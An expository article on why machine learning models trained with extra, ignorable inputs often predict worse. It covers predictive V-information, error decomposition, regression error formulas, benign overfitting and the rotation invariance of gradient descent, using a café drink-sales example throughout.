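# Why models overfit to inputs they could ignore, and how ablation results reveal it

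## Why an extra input should do no harm, and what that argument leaves out

A machine learning model is a function that predicts a target from some inputs, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of recorded examples. A model overfits when it learns patterns that hold only in those examples, so it fits them well but predicts new cases badly. Textbooks usually attribute overfitting to a model that is too large or a set of examples that is too small, but the choice of inputs matters too. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model given an extra input that it could in principle ignore predicted new cases worse than a model that never had that input.

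That ought to be impossible, or so a simple argument suggests. Take a café owner who wants to predict how many cold drinks the café will sell each day, and suppose that only the temperature matters. The owner also has a daily count of the open windows in the office block across the street. One candidate model is

drinks = a × temperature + b

and another is

drinks = a × temperature + c × windows + b.

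The *full model* receives both the needed input and the extra one, the window count. The *restricted model* is the same model with the extra input, or the connections that carry it, removed before training. Setting c to zero turns the full model into the restricted one, so the full model can express every function that the restricted model can. The full model's lowest possible error therefore cannot be higher than the restricted model's.

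The argument also applies to neural networks. A network takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through further layers, so setting all the weights on an input to zero removes its effect. *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) makes this argument about video classifiers, but reports that adding inputs made them less accurate. On Kinetics, a dataset of clips showing 400 kinds of human action, a network given only the frames labelled 72.6% of the validation videos correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the soundtrack was added, to 71.3% when optical flow (a map of how pixels move between frames) was added instead, and to 70.0% with both.

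The soundtrack contained useful information, even though adding it under ordinary training lowered accuracy. When Wang and colleagues instead weighted the training signals from sound, picture and their combination by how fast each overfitted, accuracy with sound rose to 75.8%.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compared many methods for combining inputs under controlled conditions and found that they did not reliably beat the best single-input model. For several of the more elaborate methods, the estimated probability that the single-input model was better exceeded 80%. In *SiMO* (2026), an object detector trained jointly on camera and LiDAR (laser range scanner) data did worse than a detector that used LiDAR alone.

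### The argument made exact

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the argument. It considers a collection V of functions that each take an input, or no input at all, and return a probability for every possible value of the target. V counts as a *predictive family* if it satisfies *optional ignorance*, which requires that whenever a function in V returns some set of probabilities, V also contains a function that returns those same probabilities whatever the input. A forecaster restricted to V can therefore always choose to ignore the input. Many existing models meet this condition, often because the weights on the input can be set to zero.

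The next ingredient is a measure of how badly the family predicts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a function gave to what actually happened, so confident correct predictions cost little and confident wrong ones cost a great deal. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest expected log loss that any function in V can reach on the target Y when it sees X, and H(Y | ∅) for the lowest it can reach with no input. The *predictive V-information* from X to Y is the difference:

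I(X → Y) = H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | X).

If V contains every function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear functions with a fixed spread of error, it is the R² of linear regression, up to a scale factor. Restricting V accounts for information that is present but out of reach. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text has, but no practical reader could work out the topic from it.

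The café has two inputs, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the version for several. Let C be the needed inputs and X the extra one. The V-information of X given C is

I(X → Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X),

which is the restricted model's best loss minus the full model's best loss. Their proof that it cannot be negative is short. H(Y | C) is the lowest loss the family can reach when X is stuck at some constant. By optional ignorance, each function with X stuck at a constant has a twin in V that receives the real X and disregards it, so H(Y | C) is also the lowest loss among the functions that disregard X. H(Y | C, X) is the lowest loss among all the functions in V, including those. A minimum over more functions cannot be higher. This is the café argument again, with c = 0 replaced by a general condition.

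### Irrelevant, redundant and spurious

Suppose the café owner also rolls a die each morning and writes down the result. The die is an *irrelevant input*, meaning that it is statistically independent of the target and of the needed inputs. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the V-information of such an input is zero.

The number of open windows is different, because people open windows on hot days and so the count rises and falls with drink sales. But it adds no information about sales once the owner knows the temperature, which makes it a *redundant input*. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out that a redundant input need not be a copy of another, and the window count is only a crude, noisy trace of the temperature. People who work on selecting inputs evidently don't assume that extra ones are harmless. The paper's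 rule is to keep every input with information of its own, as few as possible of those whose information overlaps, and no irrelevant ones.

A redundant input can still help a model by sparing it a computation it cannot do itself, which matters when interpreting experiments. Suppose sales grow with the square of the temperature and the owner can fit only straight lines. A column of squared temperatures is redundant, since anyone can compute it from the temperature, but it lowers the best error the owner can reach. The restricted model has a *capacity limit*, meaning that at its size it cannot represent the function it needs. A redundant input is certain not to lower the best error only if the model family is already rich enough to represent that function.

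A *spurious predictor* is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in use. Both the die and the windows can be spurious predictors. In thirty days of records, the die will correlate slightly with sales because thirty throws never balance out perfectly. This is a *chance correlation*, which exists in the finite sample but not in the distribution that produced it. The windows can fail for a different reason. If the office block installs air conditioning, its windows will stay shut in July and no longer predict sales.

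Statisticians use "spurious" for a non-causal relation that comes from coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace how machine learning researchers moved from that meaning towards judging a correlation by what it does in practice. Defining a spurious correlation as one that fails in use follows this practical approach. Leaving out causation is convenient because the window count was a useful predictor of sales until the building changed, even though it never caused any.

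### The best function is not the trained one

The proof concerns the function in the family that performs best on the true distribution of days, from which the owner's records are a small sample. Nobody has that function, because training picks a function by its fit to the sample. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that V-information measures the best loss available within the family, "not the performance of the deployed controller". It gives the example of two systems that each have one bit of V-information, though one makes no errors in deployment and the other is wrong half the time.

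The gap also shows up when researchers try to measure V-information. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate it by training two models, one with the input and one with a blank in its place, and comparing their losses on new examples. They did this with four language models on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The four estimates stayed close together for the first three passes through the training data. Then they fell, and every model's estimate was lowest after the tenth and last pass. The true quantity depends only on the distribution and the family, neither of which had changed, so the whole decline came from overfitting.

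Nesting also holds on the training sample. The full model can match the restricted model's best fit to the thirty days of records by setting c = 0, and some other c will nearly always fit better. Adding an input therefore almost always improves the fit to the sample, even if the input is the die. The extra input makes neither the best function on the true distribution nor the best fit to the sample any worse. Any harm must arise because the best fit to the sample is the wrong function, because training does not find the best fit, or because the distribution changes after training.

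Xu and colleagues put a bound on how far the sample can mislead. Call B the largest size that a log probability in the family can take, and N the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information computed from the sample differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N).

R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit pure noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of examples N grows. It is larger for richer families, and an extra input makes the family richer.

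### Where the error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard way to take a model's error apart. Their method is to line up four predictors. There is the ideal predictor, with no restriction on its form; the best function in the family on the true distribution; the function in the family that best fits the sample; and the function that the training procedure actually returns. *Approximation error* is what is lost in passing from the ideal predictor to the best function in the family. *Estimation error* is the further loss from choosing by the sample, and *optimisation error* is the loss from stopping short of the best fit. They add up:

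excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

With log loss, and with both models compared to the same ideal predictor, the V-information of the extra input equals the reduction in approximation error it provides. The no-harm argument covers only this term of the sum. The extra input improves the trained model if it reduces approximation error by more than it adds to the other two terms. The reduction is zero for an irrelevant input, and also for a redundant input if the model family has spare capacity.

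Bottou and Bousquet expect a larger family to have a larger estimation error. For a family that is linear in d weights and trained on n examples, the simplest bound on this error is proportional to √(d/n), and adding the window count raises the café's d from two to three. Such bounds are pessimistic, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the same split for neural networks but capture the sampling part by the largest gap, over all functions in the family, between error on the sample and error on the true distribution. Because the larger family contains every function in the smaller one, its largest gap must be at least as large, just as its best function must be at least as good.

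An extra input can also raise optimisation error. Training that ends far from the best fit the model could represent is an *optimisation failure*. *SiMO* gives an explanation of this kind for its camera-and-LiDAR result: the LiDAR branch of the network learns faster, dominates training, and leaves the camera branch undertrained. *Modality Competition* (2022) explains theoretically how joint training can do worse than training on the best single input, for networks that process each input separately and merge the results late.

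All of these terms assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so a change in distribution is a fourth source of error. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), theoretical results usually bound a model's error under new conditions by its error under the old ones plus some measure of the shift between them. An extra input can increase this error too. Once the offices have air conditioning, a model that relies on open windows will predict too few drinks on the hottest days, while the restricted model's predictions are unaffected. Some models cause the shift themselves. In a *rollout*, a robot's control policy receives observations produced by its own actions, and these may look unlike anything in its training data.

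An experimenter can measure *training error* on the training examples, *held-out error* on new examples from the same distribution, and *shifted error* on examples from the conditions of use, but never sees the four sources separately.

### Two ways to take an input away

An ablation removes something from a model to find out what it contributed. In a *retrained ablation*, the experimenter removes an input or component and trains again from the start, which produces the restricted model. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with networks that execute algorithms step by step. It removes the connections that carry past states, since the current state already determines the next one. In a *test-time ablation*, the experimenter removes or scrambles an input to a trained model.

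Removing an input at test time can give a different score from retraining without it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compares models trained on text alone with models trained on text and images, testing both on text alone. The models trained with images scored consistently lower across model families and datasets, though in one comparison the gap was only 68.96 against 68.99 F1 out of 100. A test-time ablation measures how much a trained model depends on an input, so the score can drop sharply even when training with that input made the model worse. Removing the window count from a café model that has learned to rely on it makes its predictions worse, even if a model trained on temperature alone would have been more accurate from the start.

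## How chance correlations in finite data raise error

For least-squares regression, we can calculate exactly how much error an irrelevant input adds. Suppose the café's sales depend on five weather readings, and the owner also rolls fifty dice each morning and includes every throw in the model. To keep the mathematics exact, we treat each input as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. We also assume that sales are a weighted sum of the inputs, with no constant term, plus random noise of variance s². The true weight of each die is zero. Least squares picks the weights with the lowest average squared error on the training examples. Any excess error must be estimation error, because a weighted sum can represent the true function, a direct calculation finds the best fit, and conditions never change.

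With n examples and p inputs, the expected errors are

training error = s²(1 − p/n)

held-out error = s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

If s² is 1, a model with perfect weights has an error of 1. The formulas then give:

| Examples | Inputs | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.945 | 1.058 |

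With 100 examples, adding the dice more than halves the training error but more than doubles the held-out error. With 1,000 examples, it raises held-out error by only about 5%. The owner would need about 1,090 days of records for the model with dice to predict as well as the five-input model does after 100 days.

### Why the dice get nonzero weights

The formula for training error comes from geometry. The n sales figures form a single point in n-dimensional space. Each input's records define a direction in that space, so the possible predictions of a model with p inputs form a p-dimensional slice of it. Least squares picks the point in the slice nearest to the actual sales. The noise points in a random direction, so on average a share p/n of its squared length falls inside the slice, where the model fits it, and the rest remains as training error. *A rigorous introduction to linear models*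 (2021) gives the full proof.

Fitting noise causes errors in the model's weights. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* that these errors add s²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected held-out error, provided n is greater than p + 1. The textbook also gives a simpler approximation for the total expected error, s²(1 + p/n), which works only when n is much larger than p. For 55 inputs and 100 examples, it gives 1.55s², while the true value is 2.25s².

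A die almost never gets a weight of exactly zero, because its throws almost always correlate by chance with the part of sales that the other inputs leave unexplained. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, each weight in the 55-input model is typically off from its true value by about 0.15, the square root of 1/44. One die with a weight of 0.15 adds 0.02 to the held-out error, but fifty such dice add 1.14. The dice also make the weights on the weather readings less accurate, which raises the error from those five weights from 0.05 to 0.11.

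Classifiers have the same problem. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) considers a linear model that learns two yes-or-no tasks, each with its own input. The paper proves that a classifier trained on limited data gives some weight to the other task's input, even when the two labels are unrelated.

The held-out formula doesn't include correlations among the inputs, so a redundant input such as the window count raises the expected error by exactly as much as a die does. The exception is a redundant input that is an exact weighted sum of the others. It adds no new direction to the slice, so the model fits no more noise than before.

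Even an input with information of its own can cost more than it contributes. Sudjianto and Burakov compare a model on all d inputs with a model on only r of them. Dropping the rest pays if the variation that only they could explain is less than

s²(d − r) / (n − d − 1).

Suppose the fifty extra inputs were informative readings instead of dice. With 100 examples, the owner should drop them unless they explain more than 1.14s² of the variation in sales, which is slightly more than the noise accounts for. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is only 0.05s². These results depend on Gaussian inputs. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations, inputs with more frequent extreme values produced larger errors than the formulas predict when samples were small.

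### Neural networks with unnecessary inputs

Neural networks often predict well with far more weights than examples, so it was not obvious that chance correlations would raise their error too. D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) tested this on several kinds of data in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*. Their simplest dataset had 30 Gaussian inputs and two classes separated by a random flat boundary. They added either irrelevant inputs ("task-unrelated" in the paper), which were random numbers, or redundant inputs ("task-related"), which were weighted sums of the original 30. They then trained linear models and small networks with a single hidden layer on varying numbers of examples, and measured data efficiency as the area under the curve of test accuracy against number of examples.

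Irrelevant inputs reduced the area, so the models needed more examples to reach a given accuracy. Redundant inputs alone did no harm, as the regression argument predicts for exact weighted sums, and they reduced the harm from irrelevant ones. The labels in this dataset contained no errors, so irrelevant inputs can do harm even without noise in the target. This happens because a small set of examples can be separated in many ways, including some that rely on the random numbers.

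The pattern held for images. D'Amario and colleagues placed handwritten digits 28 pixels wide in frames of random pixels up to 200 wide, and separately on photographic backgrounds. With photographic backgrounds and 20 training examples per digit, accuracy depended heavily on how much of the image was background. With 1,000 examples per digit, every convolutional network they tried (these slide small filters across the image) had almost perfect accuracy even with the most background. They report accuracy for different background areas, but not how many extra examples are needed to make up for the added background.

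They also trained a larger network to distinguish dog breeds, using at most 90 photographs per breed. It learned most efficiently from photographs cropped to the dog. Blacking out the background also helped, but then centring the dog or fixing its size made little further difference. The network evidently needed more examples to learn to ignore the background than to handle variation in the dogs' size and position. The published version, *The Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Is Degraded by Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2022), reports the same harm for classes that no flat boundary can separate and for other kinds of random input.

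D'Amario and colleagues point out that widening a network's hidden layers usually lowers test error, while widening its input layer with irrelevant inputs raised it, although both add weights. Their analysis of linear models may explain why. When a linear model has more inputs than training examples, its prediction for a new case depends on how similar that case is to each example. The similarity of two cases is the sum of the products of their corresponding inputs. When d irrelevant random inputs of variance v are added, their products nearly cancel between two different cases but add up to about dv between a case and itself. Each example becomes less similar to the others relative to its similarity to itself, so the model generalizes less from one case to another. Extra hidden units add no random numbers because they compute from the existing inputs.

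The result is almost the same as *ridge regression* on the needed inputs alone. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors on the training examples plus λ times the sum of squared weights, a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero. Here λ is about dv, the number of irrelevant inputs times their variance. A moderate penalty can improve predictions, but the experimenter can't adjust this one because the data determine it. Redundant inputs weaken the penalty by strengthening the useful signal. With 30 needed inputs and 300 irrelevant ones of variance 0.01, λ is about 3. If 150 of the 300 are instead copies of the needed inputs, λ falls to about 0.25.

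Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, added Gaussian noise columns to 12 real datasets. The noise hurt plain networks more than it hurt decision trees or a transformer, a network that computes for each case how much weight to put on each column. When noise made up half the columns, choosing columns with a simple statistical test before training improved the plain network on all 12 datasets. The gain was often small, such as from 79.8% to 81.1% accuracy on a particle physics dataset, but on a gesture dataset accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

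Newer models can avoid much of this error by learning about useless columns in advance. Developers train TabPFN, a transformer for tables, on millions of synthetic tables. It then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the labels of the other rows without changing its weights. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave it tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns. They added random columns to raise the total from 4 to 512, and its accuracy stayed high and stable. The same change would raise held-out error by about half in least-squares regression. The added columns still contain chance correlations, but TabPFN's earlier training included tables with unimportant columns.

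This protection has a limit, as *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer et al., 2025) describes such models as unsuited to tables with more than about 500 columns. The paper attributes this to a lack of wide tables in the original training rather than to limited capacity. After another 10,000 training steps on wide synthetic tables, the new version handled more than 30,000 columns and was more robust to noise.

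### When many weak inputs do little harm

The held-out error given by the regression formula rises sharply before the formula stops applying. With 100 examples, it is 11 at 90 inputs and 99 at 98 inputs. With 100 inputs, the model can fit all the examples exactly, and with more it can do so in infinitely many ways. The usual choice is the *minimum-norm* fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, finds this fit in linear regression if the weights start at zero. With this fit, error can fall again as the number of inputs grows past 100, a pattern known as *double descent*. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) traces this curve for minimum-norm regression and compares it with tuned ridge regression.

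Error can fall as inputs are added and still be high. Suppose the five weather readings explain as much of the variation in sales as the noise does, so that predicting zero every day gives an error of 2. If 9,995 irrelevant inputs, all of variance 1, are added to the same 100 examples, the minimum-norm fit spreads the useful signal so thinly across the 10,000 inputs that its held-out error is also 2.00. But if the irrelevant inputs have variance 0.001, they act like a ridge penalty with λ of about 10, which is mild for 100 examples. The held-out error is then roughly 1.06, almost as low as the five-input model's 1.05, even though the larger model fits every training example perfectly.

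Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it happens for minimum-norm regression. The noise in the training data has to spread over many low-variance directions, far more than there are examples, so that its effect on any new prediction is tiny. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit distorts the useful signal. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, put the conditions in a simple form for the case where N unneeded inputs share the same variance v:

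vN ≪ n ≪ N,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The needed inputs must also be few compared with n. In the café example with weak inputs, vN is about 10, n is 100 and N is 9,995, so the conditions hold. At full strength vN is 9,995, and they fail.

The exception also depends on which of the perfect fits training produces. Barzilai and Shamir note that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, in some settings tends to find the fit whose largest weight is smallest. Their sufficient condition for that fit is much stricter, vN² ≪ n, and the café example no longer meets it. They also prove that the harm can be severe for the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. If the inputs take two values at random, like coin flips, the excess error can keep growing as the number of examples increases.

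Some statisticians have proposed adding weak noise inputs on purpose. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) shows that many low-variance noise inputs have the same effect as ridge regression. In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020), a model with such inputs approaches the accuracy of the best-tuned ridge regression on the useful inputs as the number of noise inputs grows, provided their variance is tuned. *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features* (2022) bounds the error when a model has both noise inputs and an explicit ridge penalty. But noise inputs help by acting as a ridge penalty, which the model's owner could apply directly to a model with only the useful inputs. In a regression that D'Amario and colleagues ran with 10 needed inputs, 500 irrelevant ones and seven examples, the irrelevant inputs hurt when the target had almost no noise and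 helped when it had a lot.

These conditions often don't hold in practice. Many practitioners rescale every input to the same variance before training, so irrelevant inputs that varied little now vary as much as the rest. One extra sensor or a few past observations will also rarely add more inputs than there are training examples. Neural networks don't reliably show double descent either. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it.

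In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of different widths on small photographs after replacing all the labels with random ones, which made every input irrelevant. There were ten classes, so the best possible prediction was a probability of one tenth for each, with a log loss of 2.303. Every network could make this prediction by setting the weights and biases in its last layer to zero. Yet the average test loss was 8.66 near the width at which networks were just wide enough to fit all the random labels.

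Cheng and Spiegel then used a noisy form of training to sample many plausible networks instead of one, and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss to 2.303. They conclude that much of the harm near that width comes from relying on a single fit. Averaging alone may not be enough, because the averaged predictions of 16 ordinarily trained networks still got worse as width approached the peak.

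## Why gradient descent does not simply learn to ignore an input

The full model can always express the function that ignores the dice, but the number of examples it needs to learn that function depends on the training algorithm. Some algorithms can learn to ignore hundreds of irrelevant inputs with few extra examples, but plain gradient descent on an ordinary neural network can't.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Each die correlates with sales by chance, so a small weight on it reduces the training error, and gradient descent moves towards that weight. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the café's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the best fit to the records has a weight of 1 on temperature and 0.03 on one of the dice. In a linear model whose weights start at zero,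 each step moves every weight the same fraction of the remaining way to its best-fit value. When the temperature's weight reaches 0.95, the die's weight has reached 0.0285. Stopping sooner would shrink both in the same proportion.

### Rotation invariance

This behaviour follows from a symmetry. Take a table with two columns, temperature T and die D, and replace them with

(T + D)/√2 and (D − T)/√2.

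This rotates every data point by 45 degrees around the origin. No information is lost, but each column now mixes temperature with the die. To ignore the die, a model could give it a weight of zero in the old table, but in the new one it needs two nonzero weights that are exactly equal and opposite.

A training algorithm is *rotation-invariant* if applying the same rotation to the training examples and a new case does not change its prediction for that case. If the algorithm involves chance, only the probability distribution of the prediction has to stay the same.

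Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove that many neural networks are rotation-invariant under gradient descent, whatever their depth. The first layer must be fully connected, which means that each of its units takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. The later layers must depend on the inputs only through those sums. Write x for the inputs of one example, w for the weights of one first-layer unit, and U for a rotation. The proof compares a run on the original data with a run on the rotated data:

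1. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x. If the second run starts with rotated first-layer weights, all its sums match those of the first run, and so do its predictions and errors.
2. The gradient for w on one example is x multiplied by a number that depends on x only through the sums. In the second run that number is the same and the input is Ux, so the gradient is the original one rotated.
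3. After one step, the second run's first-layer weights are therefore still the first run's weights rotated. The later layers see identical sums and errors, so they change identically. The same reasoning applies to every further step.
4. The second run had to start from Uw instead of w. If the initial weights are all zero, the two are the same. If they are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, every direction is equally likely, so Uw is as likely a starting point as w.

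The two runs match at every step, so early stopping preserves the symmetry. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that momentum and an L2 penalty (as in ridge regression) preserve it too. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, breaks it, as do Adam and Adagrad, which give each weight its own step size. Decision trees that split on one input at a time are not rotation-invariant either.

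### What the symmetry costs

If only temperature matters in the original table, rotating the table can make every column matter a little. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same error on both versions, so it can't learn faster when few inputs matter.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, uses this to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed. By a standard result in learning theory, some problem with d inputs and yes-or-no labels separated by a flat boundary requires a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε to reach an error rate of ε reliably. That problem can be rotated until the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, so that the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold and the other d − 1 inputs are unnecessary. A rotation-invariant algorithm still needs as many examples as it did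 before the rotation.

Ng also proves that logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability that the answer is yes, needs far fewer examples with an L1 penalty. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Going from a thousand inputs to a million doubles the logarithm, while a linear requirement would grow a thousandfold.

In simulations, Ng trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was needed, and tuned the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties on held-out data. As the number of inputs grew, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty but quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing, with an L2 penalty. L1 also did better when every input carried some information but each had half the weight of the one before.

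### When examples outnumber inputs

Ng's theorem concerns the worst case, and the simulations had up to ten times as many inputs as examples. When the labels have no noise, more data removes the problem for linear regression, which recovers the exact weights once it has as many independent examples as inputs.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, prove that the disadvantage persists when the labels are noisy. They first rotate the problem at random. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same error on every rotation, so its error on the original problem equals its average error on the random one. That average can't be lower than the error of the best possible predictor for the random problem. In the random problem, the true weights may point in any direction, so even the best predictor can't exploit the fact that only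 one input mattered originally.

They apply this to linear regression with d inputs, of which one has a true weight of 1 and the rest have zero. The training inputs are d mutually perpendicular vectors in a random orientation, each repeated m times with fresh noise, for a total of n = md examples. If the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error of any rotation-invariant algorithm exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least

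(1 − 1/d) / (1 + m).

Suppose the café records the temperature and the rolls of 49 dice for 1,000 days. Then m is 20 and the bound is 0.047. Least squares has an excess error of 0.050 in this setting, so even the best-tuned ridge penalty or stopping time can hardly improve on it. The dice therefore add error with these methods too.

Algorithms without the symmetry can reach an excess error of order log d / n, which is 0.004 here if we ignore the constants, but the constants are large enough that the theorem guarantees no advantage at this size. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, these algorithms did much better than the theorem guarantees, while gradient descent and ridge regression only just reached the lower bound. Gaussian inputs gave nearly the same results.

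Labels can be noisy even when nobody has made a mistake. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression when the true probability of a yes depends on only a few inputs. If the training data contained the true probabilities, ordinary training would recover the exact weights once examples outnumbered inputs. Real records usually contain only outcomes, such as whether it rained, and the randomness of those outcomes acts as noise.

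Let s now stand for the number of needed inputs out of d. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the excess log loss of any rotation-invariant algorithm is at least of order (d − 1)/n. For an algorithm that writes each weight as a product, with early stopping, they give a rate of s log d / n. With five needed inputs and 1,000 examples, the rates are:

| Total inputs | (d − 1)/n | s log d / n |
|---|---|---|
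| 10 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| 55 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| 505 | 0.504 | 0.031 |

Both rates omit constants, so the first row doesn't mean that the rotation-invariant algorithm does better with ten inputs. The growth down each column is more informative. Going from 55 inputs to 505 multiplies the first rate by about nine and the second by about 1.6. If errors follow these rates, the owner would have to increase the number of examples by the same factors to keep the error steady.

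The theorem behind the second rate bounds the error in the weights, but the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows, so the rate describes only the rest of the bound. In Ghosh and colleagues' simulations, which averaged over ten datasets at each number of inputs, the measured errors were consistent with both rates.

### Why products and L1 penalties help

The product method replaces each weight w with u × v and trains both factors. Any number can be written as a product of two others, so the model can express exactly the same functions as before, and only the path of training changes.

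When a weight w is the product of u and v, the gradient for u is the gradient for w multiplied by v, and the gradient for v is the gradient for w multiplied by u. If u and v start out equal and small, w therefore changes at a speed proportional to its current size. Weights near zero barely move, and they speed up as they grow.

In the earlier example, the best fit has a weight of 1 for the temperature and 0.03 for the die. If both products start at 0.001 and the steps are very small, the die's weight is only 0.0013 when the temperature's weight reaches 0.95, compared with 0.0285 under ordinary gradient descent. Forty-nine such dice would add about 0.04 to the held-out squared error under ordinary training, but less than 0.0001 with products. Using products breaks the rotational symmetry because how fast each weight changes depends on its size, and rotating the table changes those sizes.

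Early stopping is essential here because, if training continues, the die's weight eventually reaches 0.03 as well. Warmuth and colleagues compare several algorithms that reach the same best fit by different paths. With products, the path passes very close to the true weights before moving away as the algorithm fits the noise.

When a weight w is the product of two factors u and v, an L2 penalty on the factors is equivalent to an L1 penalty on w. For a given w, the L2 penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) is smallest when u and v have equal magnitude, where it equals λ|w|.

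An L1 penalty can hold a weight at exactly zero. Its slope is λ however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the training error at a rate greater than λ. The slope of an L2 penalty is zero when the weight is zero, so every chance correlation produces some weight.

This also suggests where the logarithm comes from. To exclude all the dice, λ must exceed the largest of their chance correlations with sales. That maximum grows roughly as √(log d / n). The penalty shifts each of the s needed weights by about λ, so their squared errors add up to about s log d / n. A rotation-invariant algorithm instead makes a squared error of about 1/n on each of the d weights.

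*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that early stopping can replace the L1 penalty. If the products start extremely small, the weights, averaged over the training so far, nearly minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. This penalty weakens as training continues, so stopping earlier leaves fewer inputs in use. The match is exact if the L1 solutions satisfy a monotonicity condition as the penalty weakens, and approximate otherwise.

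Products can prevent weights from changing sign during training. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) points out this practical drawback and proposes a different update to avoid it.

Breaking the symmetry doesn't always help. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, so at first it moves the weights on temperature and the die by about the same amount. The die's weight can reach 0.03 while the temperature's weight is not much larger. Warmuth and colleagues find that Adagrad and Adam follow paths that curve away from solutions that use few inputs, and that both methods fit the noise before the signal. Their analysis covers linear models and leaves open whether the same happens in networks with hidden layers.

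The optimiser can also determine which of two useful inputs a network relies on more. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images in which both a digit and a pixel predicted the label. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, relied more on the pixel. Neither optimiser was always better when one of the features was spurious.

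### Real data and other architectures

The bounds for noisy labels assume that the inputs have a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians with equal variance. They therefore apply to the dice but not to the window count, which is correlated with other inputs. The bounds also assume that the target depends on a weighted sum of a few inputs. If every input mattered about equally, a preference for few inputs would not help.

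If the needed input varies much more than the others, a rotation-invariant algorithm can find it more easily by looking for the direction of greatest variation. Ghosh and colleagues tested inputs with unequal variances and still found a gap, but the rotation-invariant algorithm's error grew more slowly than the number of inputs. They have no proof for this case.

Experiments on real data support the general picture. Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing. A fully connected network and one with products in its first layer both classified 85% of the test images correctly. When they doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the product network still scored 85%, but the fully connected one fell to 71%, even though there were about 38 training images for every input. The fully connected network's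 largest weights averaged 0.057 on the random pixels and 0.063 on the image pixels. In the product network, they averaged 0.0025 and 0.018.

When the correct answer itself was then added as ten more inputs, the product network reached 100%, but the fully connected one reached only 98% and still gave noticeable weight to the image and the noise.

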